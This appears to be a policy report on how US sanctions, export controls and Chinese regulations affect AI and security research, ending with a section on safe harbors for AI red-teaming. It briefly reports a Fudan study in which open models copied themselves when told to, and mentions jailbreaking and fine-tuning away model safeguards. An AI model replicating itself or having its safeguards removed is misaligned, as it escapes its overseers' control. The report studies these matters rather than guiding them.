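The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the SDN list. Americans who hold property that belongs to someone on the list must freeze it. They are also "generally prohibited from engaging in transactions with" anyone listed, according to a State Department notice about Russian additions to the list. A transaction can be a payment or a service, even an unpaid one. Thompson Hine's *Department of the Treasury Announces Further Sanctions on Iran* explains that the ban also covers any organisation in which listed people together own at least half, even if OFAC hasn't named it. OFAC can fine someone who didn't know they were dealing with a listed body. The maximum fine is more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher.

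The US Commerce Department puts organisations on the Entity List when it considers them a risk to American national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them items subject to the export rules then needs a licence, which Commerce refuses by default for many of these organisations. But being listed doesn't freeze an organisation's money or forbid others from providing it with services, and published information is outside the export rules.

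For an American researcher without a licence, the practical differences are roughly these:

| Activity | With a body on the SDN list | With a body on the Entity List |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading its papers | Lawful | Lawful |
| Downloading weights it has published | Probably lawful, but untested | Lawful |
| Writing a paper together | Risky, because helping to create new work can be a service | Lawful if the American shares only published material or results meant for publication |
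| Reviewing its papers | Unsettled | Lawful |
| Paying for its staff to travel | Forbidden | Usually lawful |

The SDN rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, everyone inside the United States, and American organisations. They mostly don't apply to a Swiss researcher in Zurich, who could write a paper with a listed Russian institute if Swiss law allowed it. But the leading conferences might refuse the paper, because American foundations run them.

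### Informational materials

Most SDN sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Berman Amendment, passed in 1988, stops the president from using that act to block imports or exports of informational materials, such as books and films. A 1994 law extended the protection to any format or medium. Because of these protections, Americans can read a sanctioned institute's papers.

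OFAC has long held that the exemption covers only works that already exist, not help in creating them. In 2003 it told the IEEE, an engineering society, that the society couldn't correct even the grammar of papers from embargoed countries. The Scientist's *US reverses journal embargo* reports that OFAC reversed this decision in an April 2004 letter, which allowed the society's usual copy-editing and peer review. The letter didn't make clear whether publishers with different editing practices could rely on it.

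Publishers sued, and that December OFAC issued general licences for publishing, which allow publishing transactions without an individual application. The Iran licence is still in force. According to eCFR's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*, it covers manuscripts, books, journals and newspapers, but not if the Government of Iran is a party. OFAC's *General License G* (2014) notes that Americans may use the publishing licence to work with academic and research institutions in Iran, so Iranian universities don't count as the government for this purpose.

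The publishing licence probably doesn't cover model weights, because they aren't a manuscript. It is unclear whether they are exempt as informational materials. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because the app carried videos and other informational materials, which suggests that courts will apply the exemption to digital content, but a model is less like a book than a video is. The legal risk seems small either way, because someone who downloads public weights gives the developer neither money nor a service.

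### The NeurIPS rule of March 2026

A foundation in California runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious conferences in AI. On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook for authors with a new passage on sanctions, which *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reproduces. The foundation claimed that American law prohibited it from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions".

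The passage linked to OFAC's general search tool, which covers the SDN list and several milder ones. One of these covers companies that the US government connects with China's military, and it only stops Americans from trading in their securities. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that NeurIPS was excluding researchers from Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both of which Reuters named. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) adds the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Huawei had sponsored the conference, and in 2025 it released the weights of some of its Pangu models.

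News reports disagreed about who else the rule covered. According to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the linked database included the Entity List and the rule would have affected Tencent. That seems to be a mistake, because OFAC's tool searches neither the Entity List nor the separate Pentagon list that Tencent was on. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) contained a worse error, placing Huawei and SenseTime on the SDN list.

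The China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computing, responded on March 25 by calling on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and stop submitting papers to it (text in Zhan, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*). The federation said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if NeurIPS didn't correct its mistake.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger body with links to the government, condemned the rule the next day. On March 27 it stopped accepting applications to fund travel to the conference. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST also barred applicants for its grants from listing NeurIPS 2026 papers among their main achievements unless a Chinese academic society evaluated the papers separately.

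Researchers outside China objected too. WIRED counted at least six scholars who publicly turned down invitations to be area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group of papers. They included Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had done the job every year since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review despite having no connection to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. Two Tencent researchers also declined senior roles, according to Caixin, although the rule probably didn't cover their employer.

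NeurIPS reversed the rule on March 27. NeurIPS (2026) apologised for linking to a tool that covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It attributed the error to miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team, and accepted responsibility. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier conferences had excluded only submissions from entities on the SDN list.

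The boycott probably sped up the apology, since the conference depends heavily on Chinese researchers, but that doesn't mean NeurIPS invented the miscommunication. If NeurIPS had meant to exclude Huawei, it would have had little reason to cite a legal duty that it could easily look up.

### What remains of the rule

NeurIPS now says on its *Institutional Eligibility* page that it can't accept papers from anyone on the SDN list, or from anyone it reasonably believes "represents or is affiliated with" a listed body. It accepts papers from institutions on the milder lists. The page places OFAC in the State Department, although OFAC is part of the Treasury.

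The reversal didn't help organisations that are on the SDN list. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, reports that the list includes about 873 Chinese entities. If that figure is right, NeurIPS still excludes all of them, but many are shipping, chemical and trading companies, which produce few machine learning papers.

Even the narrower rule may exclude more people than the law requires. Someone who works for a listed institute isn't automatically on the list, and may write a paper in their own time. No court has decided whether peer review is a service under these sanctions. In 2024 OFAC settled a lawsuit by the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, which organises political conferences, and accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at them wasn't a prohibited service. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that the settlement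 came with strict conditions, and that peer review involves more work for the author's benefit than letting someone speak at a conference does.

In April The Wire China found that CAST hadn't changed its position. One Chinese scientist, a former area chair, said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared submitting would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. At that point Chinese institutions, rather than American law, gave most of them a reason to stay away.

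No country breakdown of submissions, reviewers or attendance at NeurIPS 2026 appears to be public, so it isn't clear how many people followed the boycott. Total submissions rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. In August NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, but Chinese proposals could have fallen even as the total rose.

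AI World sorted every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 by the authors' institutions, which provides a good baseline for comparison. The Wire China reports that China overtook the United States in that count. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts the share of mainland Chinese institutions at only 12% to 15%, which looks too low, since Tsinghua University alone was on 390 of roughly 5,300 papers. Someone could repeat AI World's count for 2026 and compare the change with the change at the other big AI conferences.

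Evidence from another conference suggests the effect may be small. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI, an international AI conference, in its rankings, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The article also reports that many of them couldn't get visas to attend.

### Huawei's reviewers in 2019

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Later that month, the IEEE told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers because it worried that showing them unpublished papers would count as an illegal export. Huawei's researchers could still submit papers.

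The China Computer Federation cut ties with part of the IEEE over its restriction on peer review, and several Chinese academics protested. Within days the Commerce Department explained that the export rules on sending controlled technology didn't cover peer review, and the IEEE lifted the restriction.

Both organisations excluded more people than the law required, which lawyers call overcompliance. The IEEE shut out reviewers because it misread what the Entity List forbids, while NeurIPS shut out authors because it used the wrong lists. The IEEE got an official answer, but NeurIPS narrowed its rule based on its own reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that this makes the result more fragile, because the foundation could change its reading if enforcement became stricter.

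An institution loses little by overcomplying. A conference risks a fine if it accepts one paper from a listed body, but if it rejects a hundred lawful papers, the loss falls on the authors. In the cost model, a researcher weighs a project's value against its legal risk. Here the institution weighs them instead, and it has little reason to count the project's value to the researcher. Volunteers usually run conference programmes, and they can search for an employer's name much more easily than they can find out what each list means.

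The boycotts put more pressure on NeurIPS, because a threat from thousands of Chinese authors and reviewers could damage the conference in a way that complaints from a small group could not.

### Russian researchers and Linux maintainers

Russian AI researchers have had less success. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, which relies on a social-media post, describes a paper on turning images and text into computer-aided designs. In January 2026 ICLR, another leading AI conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation. In April the organisers rejected it because the authors had done the work at a Moscow AI institute that OFAC had put on the SDN list in August 2024.

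The decision came so late because reviewers at these conferences don't know who wrote a paper. The organisers apparently discovered the institute's name on a version that the authors had posted online. A paper from a listed body can therefore go through months of review and then be rejected for a reason unrelated to the research. Machine Heart also quotes a Russian researcher who said that sanctions had affected several Russian teams since NeurIPS 2025. Wang makes a similar claim in *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* about papers that NeurIPS had already accepted, but nobody seems to have counted such cases.

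Something similar had already happened in open-source software. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), removed about a dozen people from the file that lists its maintainers. Maintainers look after a part of the code and decide which changes to accept. Most of those removed had Russian email addresses. Kroah-Hartman cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided enough documentation.

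Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change and suggested that some of the critics were Russian trolls. A few days later James Bottomley, another kernel developer, explained more clearly, based on legal advice, that people could not be maintainers if their employers were on the SDN list or controlled by a company on it. He pointed readers to the same OFAC search tool that NeurIPS linked to seventeen months later.

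The removed maintainers could still download Linux and change their own copies, but they no longer helped decide what went into the official version. Sanctions would probably affect work on open models in the same way. Although a Russian engineer could still run Qwen at home, sanctions can stop an American foundation from giving that engineer a role in a shared safety benchmark, or an American platform from hosting the results.

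It is hard to say whether the Linux removals were overcompliance. If every person removed worked for a listed company, the project may have done only what its lawyers thought necessary. But it removed people before asking for documents, so anyone wrongly removed had to prove it.

### Iran after August 2026

Sanctions on Iran cover most dealings with the country, not only those with listed parties. Researchers have relied on general licences for academic work, but OFAC suspended several of these licences on August 24, 2026. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) ended permission for academic exchanges and for services related to conferences in the United States or third countries.

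OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) does not suspend the publishing licence, so an American conference can probably still publish a paper from a university in Tehran. It may need a specific licence before it lets the author attend, even if the meeting is outside the United States, as NeurIPS's main meeting in Sydney will be this December.

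The University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) requires a review of all activities involving Iran or anyone located there. If reviewers decide a project needs a licence, the project must stop until one arrives, which can take three to twelve months or longer. UCCS's *Working with Iranian Collaborators* warns that some restrictions also apply to people outside Iran who normally live there.

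The vice chancellor for research at the university's Riverside campus told colleagues that the review also covered publication and co-authorship, which OFAC hadn't suspended (Torres, 2026). This is at most mild overcompliance, since a review isn't a ban. But a doctoral student with a deadline might find it simplest to drop a co-author in Tehran.

Independent researchers in Iran have no university to apply for a licence on their behalf, so they depend on what American platforms decide. In 2019 GitHub, where programmers store and share code, cut off Iranian users' access to their private projects. It restored full service in January 2021, after working for two years to get a licence from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office.

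### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The US government has also listed organisations that make open models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, to the Entity List, saying that Zhipu's research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this. In March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit institute that publishes open models and holds a large annual conference. BAAI also objected.

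Zhipu and BAAI had both taken part in international work on AI safety. Zhipu and other companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two months earlier, BAAI had helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists discussed which uses of AI no country should allow.

The listings made it harder for both to buy American chips, but researchers in the United States can still use their models. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the permissive MIT licence in July 2025, six months after its listing. Anyone can download it and try to break its safeguards.

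Legal risk arises when a researcher wants to send something back to the model's developer. Suppose an American finds a method of making GLM-4.5 help with cyberattacks and wants to warn Zhipu privately. Working code for the method may be subject to the export rules, and because Zhipu is on the Entity List, sending the company even ordinary items covered by those rules requires a licence. If the researcher intends to publish the code, the exclusions for published material and fundamental research should apply. Researchers who consider the method too dangerous to publish have the weakest legal position, though they have the best reason to report it privately.

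The Commerce Department has recognised this problem before. When it listed Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary licence that let people report security flaws to the company, and it later kept a narrower version. Zhipu's and BAAI's listings don't appear to have an equivalent.

There is little evidence that either organisation lost collaborators because of the listings. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research between China and the United States peaked in 2019, years before the listings, according to The Wire China. But an earlier WIRED analysis found that American and Chinese researchers had largely kept working together on NeurIPS papers. Some researchers outside China also still engaged with BAAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who both work in Canada, spoke at its conference in June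 2025.

A better answer would come from counting the American co-authors on BAAI's papers before and after March 2025, and doing the same for a similar institute that the United States hasn't listed. Papers take months to write, so any effect might not have shown up until 2026.

Some of the best-known Chinese developers of open models, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are so far not on the Entity List. In late summer 2026, rumours spread that the US government would list such companies for training their models on the answers of American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not done so by October. Congress was considering narrower measures. A Senate defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models associated with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, or models substantially derived from them. A House bill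 would restrict federal agencies but make a limited exception for security research.

If the government listed Alibaba, people could still test the Qwen models the company had already released. The main danger for researchers would be overcompliance. A university lawyer who remembered the restrictions on Huawei might tell staff to avoid the models, and hosting platforms might remove them to be safe.

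### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

Some researchers avoid Chinese colleagues who aren't on any list. The Wire China spoke to a computer science professor at a leading American public university who does only public research but is still very careful with counterparts in China, for fear of scrutiny. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," the professor said.

Much of this fear goes back to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, most of them of Chinese descent, and often accused them of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from their universities or grant agencies rather than of spying. Several cases failed. Prosecutors arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the charges a year later. A jury failed to agree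 on a verdict for Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, and a judge later acquitted him.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. The online survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022 and received 1,304 responses. Of the respondents, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them.

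The survey was under way when the China Initiative ended, a time of exceptional fear. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and they were concerned about more than government investigations, because attacks on Asian Americans had risen during the pandemic. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the fear came from the law. The team also tracked scientists' addresses in a large database of papers and found a steady rise in moves from the United States to China, though better jobs in China could explain some of that rise.

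A professor can check whether a Chinese partner is on the SDN list before agreeing to work with them. There was no such list for prosecutions under the China Initiative, because the partnership itself was usually lawful and the alleged crime was failing to declare it. Professors couldn't easily know whether prosecutors would treat an old visiting post, missing from a form, as fraud. Sanctions affect anyone who works with a listed organisation, but under the Initiative scientists of Chinese descent feared investigation even if they had cut ties with Chinese organisations.

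Researchers who consider leaving also don't necessarily leave. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still in the country. It also found signs, from more limited data, that a larger share of talented Chinese researchers were choosing not to come. A survey of professors already in the United States can't measure that change.

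The survey also doesn't show that scientists of Chinese descent avoid Chinese open models. They can test Qwen without contacting anyone at Alibaba, so fear of scrutiny may reduce joint papers more than it reduces research on the models. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates, which fits that explanation, but the finding doesn't separate safety research from other uses.

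## Chinese rules on Chinese researchers

Chinese researchers must also follow their own government's rules, which can keep them from taking part in foreign events that are open to them. The effect is easiest to measure in computer security, because hacking contests publish the winners and their prize money.

### Pwn2Own with and without Chinese teams

The hacking contest Pwn2Own began in Vancouver in 2007. Its organiser buys the flaws that contestants use and reports them to the software's makers. HP stopped sponsoring the Tokyo contest in 2015. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) traces the share of the prize money that Chinese teams won at the Vancouver contest.

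| Year | Chinese teams' winnings | All winnings | Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $115,000 | $850,000 | 13.5% |
| 2015 | $235,000 | $557,000 | 42.2% |
| 2016 | $315,000 | $460,000 | 68.5% |
| 2017 | $665,000 | $833,000 | 79.8% |
| 2018 | None | $267,000 | 0% |

The 2018 total is the sum of the $162,000 for the first day and the $105,000 for the second that Childs (2018) reported in *Pwn2Own 2018*.

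In 2017, teams from three Chinese companies, Qihoo 360, Tencent and Chaitin, took the top five places at Pwn2Own. None of them competed in 2018. The other contestants together won $99,000 more than the year before, about 15% of what the Chinese teams had been winning. This is a rough measure because prizes and targets change from year to year, but other researchers did not immediately make up for the Chinese teams' absence. Benincasa found that even in 2022 and 2023, nobody at the contest tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel.

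The government doesn't seem to have published an order banning researchers from foreign hacking contests. The best direct evidence of a ban is a Chaitin representative's statement, in the South China Morning Post's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don’t help others*, that the government told the company at the end of 2017 not to enter them. The organiser mentioned "regulatory changes in some countries" without naming China. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, attribute the ban to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A few months before the ban, the head of Qihoo 360 had argued publicly that Chinese hackers and their knowledge should stay in China.

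Chinese teams still reached the finals of another foreign contest, at the DEF CON conference in the United States, every year until 2023. Contestants there solve invented puzzles, so they don't have to reveal flaws in real products. The government therefore seems to have been more concerned about researchers revealing real flaws than about them travelling abroad.

The teams also kept looking for flaws. In November 2018 a new contest in Chengdu, the Tianfu Cup, paid $1,024,000 for 30 flaws, of which one Qihoo 360 team won $620,000, according to SecurityWeek. That was about twice as much per flaw as Pwn2Own paid in 2017, when it bought 51 flaws (Engadget, 2018), so the best teams may have lost little by staying at home. Independent researchers and university teams entered too, but Benincasa reports complaints about later contests, where big companies put many researchers into a few teams and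 left some with less money and no public credit.

Foreign software makers had more to lose. An Atlantic Council researcher who studied leaked documents from a Chinese hacking contractor concluded that the Tianfu Cup was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a government ministry (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### The 2021 rules on reporting flaws

In September 2021 new regulations on "network products", a term that seems to cover most software and connected devices, took effect in China. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product has two days to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). People who find flaws in other companies' products face limits on what they may do with them:

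- They can't publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless they agree this with the maker and MIIT.
- They can't publish code that exploits it, or exaggerate how serious it is.
- They can't give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

A student in Hangzhou who finds a flaw in an iPhone may therefore tell Apple about it, but not a colleague in Berlin. Submitting the flaw to Pwn2Own would presumably also break the rule, since the contest's organiser doesn't make the phone. China's Foreign Ministry told reporters that the regulations "explicitly support" reporting directly to makers, including foreign ones.

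Once Apple knows about a flaw, its Chinese business may have to report it to the government. The law firm Linklaters interprets the two-day reporting duty as covering the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups. Cary and Del Rosso argue that independent researchers' findings reach the state this way before a fix exists. MIIT passes reports to the police ministry and to a national response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

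It is less clear what a company's researchers must do when they find a flaw in somebody else's software. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, who worked for Alibaba's cloud business, followed normal security practice by privately reporting a severe flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software, to the foundation that maintains it. MIIT then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. The ministry may have relied on the new regulations or on its contract with Alibaba.

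### Did reports to foreign companies fall?

*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, looked at whom five American technology companies credited for finding flaws. It checked whether Chinese credits fell at three points: July 2020, when a draft of the reporting duty appeared; July 2021, when the government published the regulations; and September 2021, when they took effect. Apple, VMware and Red Hat showed no clear change at any of these points. F5 had never credited a Chinese organisation.

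At Microsoft, credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, and stayed near that level. A statistical model based on the earlier trend and reports from other countries predicted about 27 a month. Nearly all of the fall came from Qihoo 360, which had 691 credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. The United States had put Qihoo on its Entity List on June 5. The timing also fits the draft Chinese rules, but every Chinese company faced the same draft, yet Tencent kept reporting for a few months and two smaller firms more than doubled their contributions. Scott and colleagues therefore think the American listing explains the fall better than the Chinese rules do.

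There are at least two other possibilities. Reports with no credited organisation rose by a similar amount at the same time, so Microsoft may have received Qihoo's findings without crediting the company. Benincasa also found that one person, Yuki Chen, had produced 68% of the Microsoft reports from Qihoo's Vulcan team before moving to another Chinese company, Cyber Kunlun, in 2020. Some of the reports moved with Chen, though Chen may have moved because of the listing.

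Benincasa's own count covers a longer period and gives little sign of a chilling effect:

| Company | Chinese reports a month, 2017–2020 | From 2021 | Chinese share, 2017–2020 | From 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (Android) | 19 | 19 | Over 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 22 | Over 25% | 18% |
| Apple | 6 | 11 | About 15% | 28% |

Chinese researchers' share fell at Google and Microsoft because other people reported more. The Microsoft figure is about twice what Scott and colleagues found for the months after July 2020, probably because Benincasa's data run to the end of 2023 and include researchers whom Scott and colleagues didn't assign to a country.

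However, the table is a weak test of the 2021 rules. Its second period starts in January 2021, eight months before the rules took effect. The Apple data, which come from Scott and colleagues' own dataset, stop in January 2022 and so include only five months under the rules. Anonymous reports also fell from 23% to 7% of Microsoft's total, which could make Chinese reports look more common without any real increase.

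These counts also cannot show whether the Chinese government saw a flaw first. Benincasa thinks researchers probably report to both the government and the foreign company. Telling Chinese teams not to attend a contest cut their attendance to zero, but the duty to share flaws with the state had no clear effect on how many flaws they reported abroad.

### Releasing and testing models in China

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. The regulation therefore doesn't cover a professor in Beijing who fine-tunes Qwen in private to remove its safeguards. A company that launches a public chatbot usually has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The official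 standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including political ones.

Publishing is riskier than testing in China, as it is elsewhere, but in China the reason is censorship. Chinese law forbids a wide range of political content online, so a red-teamer who posts a model's criticism of the Communist Party as proof of a jailbreak could be punished for the post itself. Researchers abroad are probably freer to publish work on how Chinese models handle politics.

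The 2021 regulations could also apply if a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product. A researcher in Shanghai could then tell Alibaba about an unpublished jailbreak of Qwen but not discuss it with a co-author in Canada. Chinese authorities do not seem to have said publicly whether jailbreaks count.

### From the July talks to the October draft

In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu) to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The report relied on three unnamed people, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that the meetings covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.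 Policy analysts interviewed by Shen (2026) for *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* said a change in the rules might be close.

Ten days later President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some people took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next spoke about risk and the need to "ensure security and controllability". Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Open models win Chinese companies attention and goodwill abroad, and officials probably feel able to control political dissent at home without restricting them. Webster thinks models' improving hacking abilities are a more likely reason for a clampdown than dissent.

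On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes three tests for large models: training with 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments. Training DeepSeek's V3 in 2024 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the first threshold. The top-ten test could cover a much smaller model, and the draft doesn't name the assessments, so a lab might not know in advance whether its next model is covered.

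The draft does almost the opposite of what the July reports suggested. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs, and the controls would apply to moving the technology itself abroad. Technology already public through open release or academic publication would be exempt. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft offers automatic licences for new open releases. A few limits are stricter, including a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

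Since October 16, a separate rule has required companies to register certain transfers in advance, including licences for use overseas. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by October 22, according to an account affiliated with state television. This suggests that registration can be quick for well-known companies, but it is little guide to how a small university group would fare.

Staff at the leading labs seem to be the most affected so far. Reuters reported that researchers there were asking whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. Few academics have unreleased weights large enough to meet the first two tests, and hobbyists mostly work with models that are already public.

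### Travel limits on AI staff

Less is known about limits on travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. Those who went were supposed to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many safety researchers missed a trip.

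A travel limit would also do less damage than it did at Pwn2Own, where contestants had to attend in person. Researchers can publish a paper or a set of weights from Hangzhou, and the paper can still appear at a foreign conference if a co-author can travel.

### What Chinese labs publish about safety

Chinese institutions do publish safety research on open models, including alarming results. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Llama made a working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. The researchers warned that AI had crossed a "red line", although the trials were few and the models were following instructions.

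Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested open and hosted models in July 2025 for seven kinds of serious risk, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and published the results with a framework for managing those risks. That autumn, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of open models that check prompts and answers for harmful content. In safety tests reported in its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek found that the model was much easier to jailbreak without the filter used on the company's own servers. People who download the model run it without that filter.

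The main gap is in pre-release tests against malicious fine-tuning. Most American developers of open models don't report such tests either, so Chinese law is not an obvious explanation.

### From software flaws to open models

The Pwn2Own case is fairly good evidence that if Beijing told its AI companies to stop doing something abroad, they would probably obey within months, without a published law, and foreign researchers wouldn't quickly replace them. The evidence on the 2021 rules gives much less reason to expect registration or reporting duties to reduce the safety research that Chinese labs publish.

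A secret software flaw is useful to a spy agency because nobody else knows about it. But anyone who downloads an open model such as Qwen can look for weaknesses in it, so keeping Chinese researchers at home would not hide its weaknesses.

When Chinese teams left Pwn2Own, foreigners carried on working on the same products. If Chinese companies stopped releasing new models and kept their best weights private, neither foreign researchers nor most Chinese academics could work on those weights. Older models would remain available, but researchers would learn less and less about the newest ones by studying them.

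Researchers could check the registration rule's effect by comparing the year before October 16, 2026 with the year after. They could count how many capable models Chinese companies released openly and how many outside safety papers examined each one. American and European releases could serve as a control, since companies may also close their models to make more money.

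## Safe harbors: what they protect and whom

Companies and governments can remove some of these legal risks by offering a safe harbor, which is a promise not to act against anyone whose research meets stated conditions. Under a legal safe harbor, a company agrees not to sue researchers, and under a technical safe harbor, it agrees not to ban their accounts. A company can offer one without the other, so a researcher could be protected from a lawsuit and still lose access halfway through a study.

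### The 2024 proposal

The best-known plan for AI comes from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The 23 authors wanted AI companies to offer both kinds, and they drafted wording for companies to adopt. On the legal side, a company would promise:

- not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy, including under section 1201 of the DMCA;
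- to treat that research as authorized access under the CFAA;
- to waive any terms of use that forbid the research, but only for the purposes of that research;
- to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues.

Under the technical promises, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, let independent reviewers assess applications for access, hear appeals, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It also couldn't restrict a project merely because the results might hurt its business.

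In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the company had put in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Within those limits, they could try to get any output the company's usage policy forbids.

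A safe harbor gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues made their proposal, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so either could decide that a researcher who published an embarrassing paper had acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this discretion the most important thing to change. Under their plan, researchers could defend their conduct in court, where a judge would look at what they had done.

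The definition of good faith can also cause problems. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". IBM probably means damage to its systems, but a nervous researcher could think the phrase includes bad publicity.

Courts are too slow to save an account, so Longpre and colleagues sketched a separate procedure for suspensions:

1. Before starting, the researcher registers their name, API key, institution, topics and timetable.
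2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the flagged prompts fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. The company can still suspend someone who passes these checks, but must then explain why to the institution or the project's supervisor.
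5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

The legal promise would cover a hobbyist on the same terms as a professor, but the account procedure would not, because a hobbyist has no institution to name or department head to vouch for them.

Neither promise in the draft commitments mentions paying a researcher's legal costs or damages. The open letter that accompanied the paper claimed that a legal safe harbor would "indemnify" good-faith research (quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024), a word that normally means covering those expenses. If someone other than the company sued a researcher, the company would only have to confirm that the researcher had followed its rules.

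### What companies offered, and what changed

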